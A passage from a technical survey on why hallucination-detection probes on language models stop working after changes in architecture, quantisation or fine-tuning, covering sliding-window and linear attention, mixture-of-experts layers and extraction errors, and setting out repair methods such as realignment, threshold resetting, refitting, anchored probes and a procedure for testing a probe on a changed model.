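DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate of a vector separately instead of dividing the vector by its length. It cut the largest activation by 96% but made attention sinks more common. A norm-based score would therefore change greatly on this model, while scores that depend on sinks might change much less.

The model in the last row has the standard architecture and differs only in its training. When the loss excluded the early positions in each text, sinks became much rarer and the largest activation grew tenfold, yet perplexity stayed the same. Knowing a model's components is therefore not enough to tell whether an old threshold will work.

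A gate's effect also depends on where it is placed. When Qiu and colleagues gated only the value vectors, the largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

Changes to normalisation are already common in released models. According to *LLM Architecture Evolution*, a survey on a personal blog (jianyuh, 2025), Gemma 3 normalises both before and after each module, and OLMo 3 normalises after it. This affects any score based on the length of a feed-forward output, because the length after normalisation is a poor measure of how much the module originally produced, and the length before it is not the size of what enters the residual stream.

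### Sliding windows and sparse attention

In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. According to jianyuh, Gemma 3 has five of these layers, each with a 1,024-token window, for every layer that can attend to the whole text. In long documents, the attention a source passage receives therefore depends on its position.

Suppose a prompt contains a 3,000-token document followed by a 50-token question, and a layer uses a 1,024-token sliding window. At the 100th token of the answer, the window covers 100 answer tokens, the question and the last 874 tokens of the document, so the layer's heads cannot attend to the first 2,126. From the 974th answer token onwards, the window contains none of the document, so source attention in such layers is zero whether or not the document supports the answer.

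An average over all layers would therefore fall during a long answer for purely mechanical reasons, and a probe could wrongly flag this as drift away from the source. Information from the document can still reach the answer through the full-attention layers, or through intermediate tokens that already carry it. The opening token also drops out of the window, so it cannot serve as an attention sink in the windowed layers.

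Earlier results do not show how serious this is. The readers used by Singh, Paudel and Roy included two Gemma 2 models, which alternate full attention with a 4,096-token window, and one of these had the best RAGTruth score. But the researchers cut each source to 1,200 characters, so the text was probably too short for the window to exclude anything.

Sparse attention selects tokens by estimated relevance instead of recency. In DeepSeek's version, a small scoring module selects a subset of the earlier tokens, and the main attention heads use only those. If a layer keeps 2,000 tokens out of 100,000, the maximum entropy of its attention falls from 11.5 to 7.6 nats. A source token outside the subset gets no weight from any head, and a tiny change in its relevance score can move it into or out of the subset. The module's selections might be a useful signal of whether a relevant passage was available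 to the heads, but that needs testing.

GLM-5.4 combines several of these designs. According to Raschka, it uses sparse attention, plus a 128-token window on the second pass through the repeated layers. Source attention in layer 30 would therefore depend on which pass was recorded, even for the same token.

### Shared keys, compressed keys and several residual streams

Grouped-query attention lets several heads share keys and values. The standard model of Qiu and colleagues, for example, has 32 query heads but only 4 sets of keys and values. Each query head still has its own attention map, so source attention and entropy are defined as before. But a script that reads value vectors will get 4 per token instead of 32, and must match each one to the right eight heads. An error in one stored key also affects eight attention maps, so errors in different heads are no longer independent.

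Multi-head latent attention, which GLM-5.4 also uses, stores a compressed vector for each token in place of full keys and values. The heads still have attention weights, but efficient software often merges the decompression step into neighbouring matrices and never forms the full keys or values. A probe that weights attention by the length of the value vectors must then rebuild those vectors first. It can't use the lengths of the compressed vectors instead, because they need not match the lengths of any head's values.

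In a May 2026 article covering open models from Gemma 4 to DeepSeek V4, Raschka also lists key-value sharing, compressed attention and manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) among recent developments. mHC replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams that mix between layers, so the hidden state after a given layer is a set of vectors. A linear probe can read one of these vectors, their average or all of them concatenated, and its inputs differ with each choice. The ICR score relies on the change between layers being equal to the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs, but this no longer holds under mHC because the change also includes the mixing.

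### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward modules, called experts, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. The larger models by Qiu and colleagues use 8 of 128 experts for each token. This design changes the definitions of the feed-forward signals but not those of the attention signals.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the length of the feed-forward output depends on which experts the router picks as well as on what each expert computes. So does ReDeEP's memory score, which measures how much the feed-forward module changes the next-token prediction. Probes on individual neurons have a further problem, because most of the neurons produce no value for a given token. When two experts' scores are close, rounding can also make the router replace one with the other, so the layer's output jumps instead of shifting slightly.

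Hidden-state probes can still work on mixture-of-experts models. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, to predict whether its solution to a maths problem would be correct, and these reached an AUROC of about 0.785. A probe transferred from other models through shared examples scored only 0.524. They suggest that routing may have contributed to the poor transfer, but GPT-OSS differs from the other models in too many ways for the experiment to identify the cause.

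### Layers without a softmax attention map

Linear attention dispenses with the softmax. In its simplest form, each head keeps a matrix S and updates it with every token's key k and value v:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and outputₜ = Sₜqₜ,

where q is the query. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, which makes long documents much cheaper to process. It also means that the head keeps a running summary instead of a separate record of each source token.

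Multiplying out the formula gives outputₜ = Σⱼ (kⱼ · qₜ)vⱼ, so kⱼ · qₜ is a kind of implied attention weight. But these weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. If they were 0.8, −0.3 and 0.1, the entropy formula would require the logarithm of a negative number. Taking absolute values and rescaling them would avoid this, but the result would be a different signal from the attention entropy that earlier probes used and would need its own test.

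More advanced versions, such as DeltaNet, erase part of the matrix before writing to it, so the implied weight of a source token also depends on the tokens after it. State-space layers such as Mamba also carry forward a fixed-size summary. A probe can recompute the implied weights for many of these layers, but doing so for every pair of tokens brings back the quadratic computation that the design avoids.

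These layers are now common in leading open models. Raschka, in *attention mechanism distribution*, counts 15 models that combine linear or similar recurrent layers with attention layers, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8. Another seven use Mamba or related recurrent layers, among them Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3's hybrid attention in-house, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

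Most hybrids keep some ordinary attention layers, so an attention probe may still have part of its usual input. For example, a 48-layer model that uses softmax attention in every fourth layer has 12 sets of attention maps instead of 48. If the software returns them as a list, the fourth entry belongs to layer 16, and a script that treats it as layer 4 will run without raising an error.

Aiersilan's entropy detector reads the first, middle and last layers. In this example, the first and middle layers (1 and 25) would have no softmax map, and the first layer gave Aiersilan's best results on HaluEval. Refitting a probe on the 12 remaining softmax layers might work well, because attention heads often carry overlapping information. But information from the document could also reach the answer through the linear layers, so low attention to the document in the softmax layers would be weaker evidence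 that the model had not used it.

Hybrid designs affect hidden states too. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes "pre-attention spikes and inter-spike plateaus". If activations spike just before the attention layers, the hidden-state norm at a given depth will depend partly on how close the next attention layer is, and a probe that uses this norm could need quite different thresholds at two neighbouring layers.

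### Maps that the software never stores

A model can use ordinary softmax attention and still return no attention map. Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, compute the weights block by block and then discard them, keeping only running totals, because writing out the full map is slow and takes a lot of memory.

One fix is to run the finished answer through the model again with a slower implementation that returns the attention maps. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 4,000 tokens, the full maps contain 16.4 billion numbers, or about 33 GB at 16 bits each. At 100,000 tokens, they would take about 20 TB. A second pass also processes the document again, so the probe loses much of its computational advantage.

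Most source-attention and entropy probes need only the attention-map rows for the answer's tokens. A program can save the queries for those tokens, take the keys from the model's cache and recompute the softmax one layer at a time. For a 200-token answer to a 100,000-token document, each layer's map takes about 1.3 GB, and the program can delete it after extracting the signals.

Entropy does not require a stored map at all. If zⱼ is the raw score of token j and Z = Σ exp(zⱼ), then

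H = log Z − (Σ zⱼ exp(zⱼ)) / Z.

A fused kernel can accumulate both sums block by block. Source attention needs only one extra total, for the tokens in the document. SinkProbe is harder to accommodate because it averages the weight that each token receives, but a kernel could keep one total per token and head instead of one number per pair of tokens. These storage requirements follow from the formulas, but the actual overhead would depend on the hardware and the kernel's implementation.

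A recomputed attention map can also be wrong but still look valid. Many models rotate the queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them. If a script uses the vectors from before that rotation, the softmax still gives positive weights that add up to 1, but they are not the weights the model used. Leaving out a learned sink term, a window or the scaling factor causes similar errors.

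### The wrong tensor with the right shape

The same name can refer to different things in different models and software libraries. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the Llama and Gemma 3 code both have a module called "post_attention_layernorm". Llama's module normalises the running sum after the attention output has been added to it, while Gemma 3's normalises the attention output alone, before the addition. A script that records this module's output gets a vector of the expected width from either model, but only Llama's vector includes the running sum from earlier layers.

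Verbal descriptions can be equally unreliable. *EnsemHalDet* takes its hidden states after the final normalisation in each layer. In a Llama-style layer, the last normalisation comes before the feed-forward module, so its output excludes what that module adds. In a Gemma 3 layer, the last normalisation applies to the feed-forward output alone. Someone who followed the description literally on both models would compare two different quantities.

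Errors in counting layers are harder to notice. Aiersilan records one more hidden state than the model has layers, because the list starts with the token embeddings. Entry 16 is the state after the 16th layer, but a program that numbers layers from 0 uses "layer 16" for the 17th. Neighbouring hidden states are often similar, so a probe that reads the wrong one may lose only a little accuracy. Its builder could easily blame that loss on quantisation or a change in the questions. The final entry can cause a larger error, because some implementations apply the model's last normalisation only to that entry.

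Simple arithmetic checks can catch several of these mistakes. In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state before a layer plus the recorded attention and feed-forward contributions should equal the hidden state after it, apart from rounding. Multiplying a recomputed attention map by the value vectors should reproduce the head's output before any gate. These checks need no labelled answers, and they can distinguish an extraction error from a real change in the hallucination signal before anyone refits the probe.

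## Repairing probes and making them portable

Repairing a probe after its model changes often takes far less effort than building a new one, but the right remedy depends on why the probe stopped working. The table lists the main remedies in order of increasing effort.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the extraction code | Arithmetic checks | A probe that reads the wrong layer, token or vector |
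| Reset the threshold | New scores for answers known to be correct | Scores that shifted but kept their order |
| Realign the hidden states | The same unlabelled texts, run through both models | A signal that moved to a different direction |
| Refit on stored answers | Old labelled answers, run through the changed model | A different number of heads, layers or coordinates |
| Refit on new answers | Labels for the changed model's own answers | New kinds of error |

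Anchored representations and separate reader models take more work to set up but need less repair later. When a probe needs both realignment and a new threshold, realignment has to come first because it changes the scores the threshold is applied to.

### Realigning hidden states without labels

In Duan's tests, fine-tuning often damaged frozen probes, while new probes fitted on the changed models recovered nearly all the lost AUROC. Label-free realignment aims for the same recovery with the old probe:

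1. Choose a set of texts, without labels, that the final test will not use.
2. Run each text through both models and record the hidden state at the probe's layer and token. Call the original state h and the changed one h′.
3. Fit a matrix A so that Ah′ is as close as possible to h across the texts.
4. Give the frozen probe Ah′ instead of h′.

For a linear probe, the new score is w · (Ah′) + b, which equals (Aᵀw) · h′ + b. A builder can therefore compute Aᵀw once and use it as the probe's weights, with no extra computation afterwards.

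In the earlier two-coordinate example, the hallucinated answers moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) moves them and the correct answers back, so the old probe works again. Finding this matrix requires no labels, only each text's hidden state before and after the move.

Duan gives the transformation as Ah′ but not the method for fitting A. There are two common choices. Ridge regression minimises

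Σ ‖Ah′ − h‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where λ penalises large entries in A. Orthogonal Procrustes minimises only the first term but restricts A to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Its solution comes from the singular value decomposition of the matrix Σ hh′ᵀ. If that decomposition is USVᵀ, then A = UVᵀ. A rotation cannot undo a constant shift, such as the one that weight rounding can cause, so it helps to subtract each model's average state first.

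Duan tested realignment on 216 cases, of which 105 needed no repair and the other 111 all recovered. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, close to the original 0.855. Random rotations, and matrices fitted on mismatched pairs of texts, made the probes much worse, so the recovery depends on pairing each text with itself.

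Duan's definition of recovery is lenient. A probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass at 0.71. The personal-information probes did much better than that minimum. But they had lost at least 0.13 AUROC under each of the three updates tested, so the updates were almost certainly fine-tuning and not quantisation alone.

A matrix can rearrange the information in a hidden state but cannot add any, so the recovery confirms that the signal had moved and was not lost. If a change to the model gave correct and hallucinated answers the same hidden state, the matrix A would map both to the same point. Such overlap could happen at 2 bits, where a model's computation can break down.

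*HalluWord* (2026) transferred hallucination probes between six models that take images as well as text. It fitted ridge maps between the models' hidden states and kept each source probe and its threshold unchanged. Across the 30 transfers, the average F1 for flagging hallucinated words was 84.9%. All six models read the same supplied answers, so the result shows that their hidden states can be aligned, but not that the transferred probes catch each model's own mistakes.

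Those mistakes are a more basic limit on realignment. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used Procrustes maps fitted on 600 ordinary sentences to move probes between six models from four families. On three tasks where the label depends only on the input, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. On TruthfulQA they kept 86%, with an AUROC of 0.82. When the probes had to predict whether the new model would change its answer to agree with the user, the AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This was partly because the models gave in on different prompts, so the old labels were often wrong for the new model. A hallucination probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly could fail the same way.

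A probe can still fail when Ah′ closely matches h. Alpman and Altun found that ridge regression and neural networks reproduced the target states better than Procrustes did, but the probes transferred worse. These flexible maps shrink some directions more than others, which can distort the direction the probe uses. Realignment also restores any shortcut the original probe used, such as relying on answer length.

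### Resetting the threshold

Realignment can restore a probe's ranking and still leave too many false alarms. Shire and Kim tested it on 27 combinations of model update and dataset, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate. The actual rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5, in either direction, in all 27 cases with ridge maps and in 13 with Procrustes. These results show that a realigned probe's threshold needs to be checked. The frozen probes had lost little AUROC before realignment, so the study did not test whether realignment can repair a badly damaged ranking.

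A builder can reset the threshold by scoring known negatives on the changed model and picking the value that only 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored harmless prompts, and the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02% in the nine cases they tested. In the earlier invented example, where every score rose by 0.3, the new threshold would be 2.63 instead of 2.33, and the probe would catch 37% of hallucinations again.

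Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update it caught 79.1%, but its false-alarm rate was 15%. Resetting the threshold cut detection to 35.1%, slightly below the original rate. If a change moves the two classes closer together, no threshold can fully restore both rates.

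A builder can reset a hallucination probe's threshold using stored correct answers as the known negatives. These need no new labels, because an answer stays correct whichever model processes it. However, this threshold fixes the false-alarm rate only for stored answers, and the changed model's own answers may differ in length and wording. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set on harmless prompts from one dataset raised too many false alarms on another. It is therefore safer to set the final threshold on a sample of the changed model's new answers, checked for correctness.

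Choosing a threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before requires no labels, but it works only if the share of bad cases stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the extra harmful prompts had high scores and pushed the threshold up. False alarms fell to between 12% and 31% of the target, and detection fell to about a fifth of harmful prompts on one dataset. Since quantisation can change how often a model hallucinates, this is a poor method for a quantised model.

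### Refitting with labels

If the old labelled answers are still available, a builder can refit a probe without new labels by running them through the changed model and fitting a new probe to the resulting numbers. Alpman and Altun think this takes few resources and is usually better than transferring a probe. It also works for attention probes and for models with a different number of heads, and it lets the builder choose a new layer.

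Old answers contain few examples of the changed model's new mistakes, so it still helps to label some of its new answers, though fitting a probe may not take many. The transferred probes did about as well as new probes fitted on 21 labelled examples from the target model for TruthfulQA and 57 for maths. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also found that a few positive examples can be enough if negative ones are plentiful, though one of its tasks was spam detection, which is much easier than finding factual errors.

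Testing a probe takes many more labelled examples than fitting it. Twenty-one examples might be enough to find a good direction for a probe, but they are too few to tell whether it flags 1% or 5% of correct answers.

### Describing each answer by its angles to shared examples

A linear probe depends on one model's coordinates. Anchored representations avoid this by describing each text by its angles to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos compute the angle between a text x and each anchor aⱼ as

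rⱼ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aⱼ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aⱼ)‖) ).

In the main version, g(x) joins the hidden states from all layers end to end. With 300 anchors, every model, whatever its width and depth, produces 300 numbers per text. Once a new model has processed the anchors, a probe fitted on another model's numbers can run on it unchanged, without any labels from the new model.

The table shows an invented example with three anchors. Model A has two coordinates and model B has three.

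| Text | Vector in model A | Vector in model B | Angle to the new answer, in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 53° |
| Anchor 2 | (1, 1) | (0, −2, 2) | 8° |
| Anchor 3 | (0, 1) | (0, −2, 0) | 37° |
| New answer | (3, 4) | (0, −8, 6) | – |

The two models' vectors have different lengths and directions, but the probe gets the same three inputs from both. The inputs match exactly only because model B's vectors are a rotated and enlarged copy of model A's. Real models match only roughly, so whether a probe transfers has to be tested.

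Bakker and Louizos compared anchored probes from other models with probes fitted on the target model. They chose the source model without using labels from the target. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Task | Raw probe fitted on the target | Anchored probe fitted on the target | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, right option of two | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, right option of two | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
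| SciQ, right option of two | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails, unsafe answers | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat, unsafe answers | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500, correct solutions | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The scores on SciQ and MMLU are weak evidence about hallucination detection. The probe has to identify the right option, and the models chose correctly 95.8% of the time on SciQ and 87.4% on MMLU. A probe that only detected which option the model was about to choose would score very well but miss every error. The MATH-500 result is more relevant because the probe predicts, after only 128 tokens, whether the model's own solution will be correct. The transferred probe did as well on this task as a raw probe fitted on the target.

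Transfer failed in two notable cases. On TruthfulQA, most of the drop in performance came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that dataset, where every transferred probe scored close to chance. On GPT-OSS-20B's maths solutions, the transferred score was 0.524, also close to chance. A refitted anchored probe worked well on these solutions, so the angles contained the signal, but the rule learned on other models did not fit this one. Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work. For now, a builder needs labelled answers from the new model to find out whether a transferred probe works.

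Anchors can also protect a probe when the same model is updated. After fine-tuning, anchored probes on Qwen2.5-7B that combined six layers lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points of AUROC, far less than the raw probes did. The anchored probes compared the updated model's states with anchor states saved from the original. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model often gave worse results, especially on the 3B model. Anchored probes on single layers were not reliably better than raw ones.

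In Alpman and Altun's comparison, realigning a single layer with Procrustes beat the all-layer anchored method by 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC, depending on probe type, and required much less computation. Realignment is probably the better first choice for a builder who can run the same few hundred sentences through both models.

### ACT-ViT: one adapter for each model

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT-ViT, a detector that learns to translate between models from labelled answers. It uses the hidden states of every layer and answer token, because the best layer and token to probe vary between models. On both Llama and Qwen, the layer and token that worked best for Mistral-7B scored about 7 points below each model's own best choice.

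The method arranges the hidden states in a grid of layers by tokens, like the pixels of an image. It reduces the grid to a fixed size by keeping the largest value of each coordinate within each group of cells. An adapter, which is a matrix specific to each language model, then converts the resulting vectors to a common width. Finally, a vision transformer, a network originally designed for images, produces the hallucination score using the same weights for all the language models.

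To use ACT-ViT on a new model, a builder trains only the adapter and leaves the shared network unchanged. The researchers report that this beats standard probes fitted on the new model. Unlike anchored probes and realignment, it still needs labelled answers from that model.

The adapter also cannot undo every change of coordinates, because it acts after the pooling step, which keeps only the largest values. The largest values of rotated vectors are not a rotated version of the original largest values. The shared network may learn to tolerate this, but an exact correction would have to come before the pooling.

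ACT-ViT's score depends on how the data is split. In a later comparison in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), it scored 0.868 on a question-answering dataset with Qwen2.5-7B when answers to the same question could appear in both training and test data, and 0.828 when each question was kept to one of them. ACT-ViT also needs a lot of storage, at 6.25 MiB per answer even after pooling, according to *ActMap* (2026).

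### A fixed model that reads every answer

A probe does not need the generator's internals if a separate model reads the finished answer, as in the detector with eighteen signals. *Grounding Probes* does this more simply, with only a linear probe on the separate model's average hidden state.

With this design, quantising, fine-tuning or replacing the generator changes only the text, not the probe's coordinates. On RAGTruth, the version with a 14-billion-parameter reader had AUROCs from 0.811 on GPT-4's answers to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's, averaging 0.857 over six generators. The pooled score of 0.894 is higher partly because hallucination rates differ between generators.

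Probing the hidden state worked much better than prompting the same four readers to judge whether the source supported each answer. Prompting gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same reader. The researchers tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

The main loss is information about the generator's own uncertainty. If one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.40, but both output the same sentence, the reader gives both answers the same score. This should matter less for ungrounded answers, because the reader receives both the source and the answer. It could matter a lot for factual errors when there is no source, where the generator's uncertainty may be the best available evidence. The researchers did not compare their probe with one on the generator's own hidden states, so the size of this loss is unknown.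 A system with access to the generator could add its token probabilities as a second signal.

The reader also has to stay fixed. During development, the researchers accidentally fitted and ran the probe at different numerical precisions, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. They do not name the formats, so this is not a clean test of quantisation. But a loss of 0.16 is far larger than quantisation usually caused in Duan's tests, and it involved a hallucination probe. Quantising the reader to save memory is therefore riskier than quantising the generator.

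A new generator can still require a new threshold. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which were hallucinated, F1 at the default threshold was about 0.40, compared with 0.763 overall. The extra pass took 60 milliseconds per answer with a 3-billion-parameter reader and 198 milliseconds with the 14-billion-parameter one.

### How to test a probe on a changed model

A good test separates changes in the model's internal signals from changes in the text it writes. The following procedure does this by starting with identical texts.

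1. **Save a baseline before the change.** Collect finished answers of the kind the system handles, labelled correct or hallucinated. Keep the original scores, hidden states and threshold. A false-alarm rate of 1% needs a large sample: with 1,000 correct answers, chance alone can easily produce anything from 4 to 16 flags. With 5,000, the measured rate will usually be between 0.7% and 1.3%.

2. **Check that the inputs really match.** Compare the token sequences, not only the visible text. Llama 3.1's chat template, for example, adds a default system block that Llama 3's does not have. Then run the arithmetic checks on the extracted vectors.

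3. **Run the identical texts through both models.** Report the average score shift and its spread, separately for correct and hallucinated answers. Count verdict changes in each direction, and measure the false-alarm rate, the detection rate and AUROC at the old threshold where one applies. Scoring the texts twice on the original model shows how much variation comes from the hardware and batch size. If the system quantises its key-value cache, the test should feed in the answer one token at a time so that the probe reads the cached values.

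4. **Use the results to choose a repair.** If AUROC holds but the false-alarm rate moves, reset the threshold. If AUROC falls, fit a new probe on the same texts. A good score from the new probe means that the signal moved, so the builder can keep that probe or realign the old one. A poor score means that the signal is weak at that layer, and another layer or a separate reader may work better.

5. **Let the changed model write new answers.** Use the same settings as in deployment, and label a random sample that includes answers the probe did not flag. Report the measures from step 3 again, except the shifts between paired scores, and add the hallucination rate and the share of flags that are right. Set any new threshold on one part of the sample and test it on another.

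Counting changed verdicts can reveal problems that the false-alarm rate misses. Suppose the original model's probe flags 10 of 1,000 correct answers, and the changed model's probe also flags 10, but only two are the same. The false-alarm rate is still 1%, yet 16 verdicts have changed. If scoring the original model twice changes only one or two verdicts, the probe is responding to something different in the changed model.

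A probe can also pass on identical texts but do badly on new answers. In that case, realignment is unlikely to help, because the internal numbers are still usable and the answers have changed. The builder needs to look at the new errors and refit the probe with some of them in its training data.
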